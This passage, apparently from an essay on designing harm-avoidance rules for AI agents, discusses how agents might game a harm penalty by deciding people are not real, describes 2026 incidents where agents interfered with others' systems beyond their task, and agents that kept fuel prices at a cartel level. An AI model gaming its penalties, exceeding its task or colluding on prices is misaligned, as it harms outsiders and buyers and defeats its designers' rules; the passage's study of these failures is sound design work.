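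An agent may also have a motive to leave people off the list. If it loses points for harming real people, it can avoid the loss by sparing them or by concluding that they are not real. Tennant and colleagues' rule-following learners used a similar loophole by avoiding partners they could owe something. A designer could require the agent to treat everyone it encounters as real unless a responsible person confirms otherwise. Some agents would then be too cautious in simulations, but that seems acceptable if it protects people like the maintainer.

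In both of the 2026 incidents, a simpler rule against interfering with anyone's systems without their permission would have been enough. An agent can follow that rule without estimating any losses, and many of the agents involved already recognised that they were exceeding their task. But this rule would not help the drivers in Germany, who agreed to every purchase. Their complaint is that they paid more than they would have if the stations had competed. To count that as harm, someone has to justify using the competitive price as the baseline.

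The baseline has to allow some losses. A station that cuts its price takes customers from its rival, and in the table above the rival's profit falls from 33.7 to 11.8. If agents had to avoid causing any such loss, they could never compete, and buyers would again pay the cartel's price. A designer who wants to protect outsiders therefore has to decide which of their losses count, and cannot leave that decision to the agents that stand to gain.
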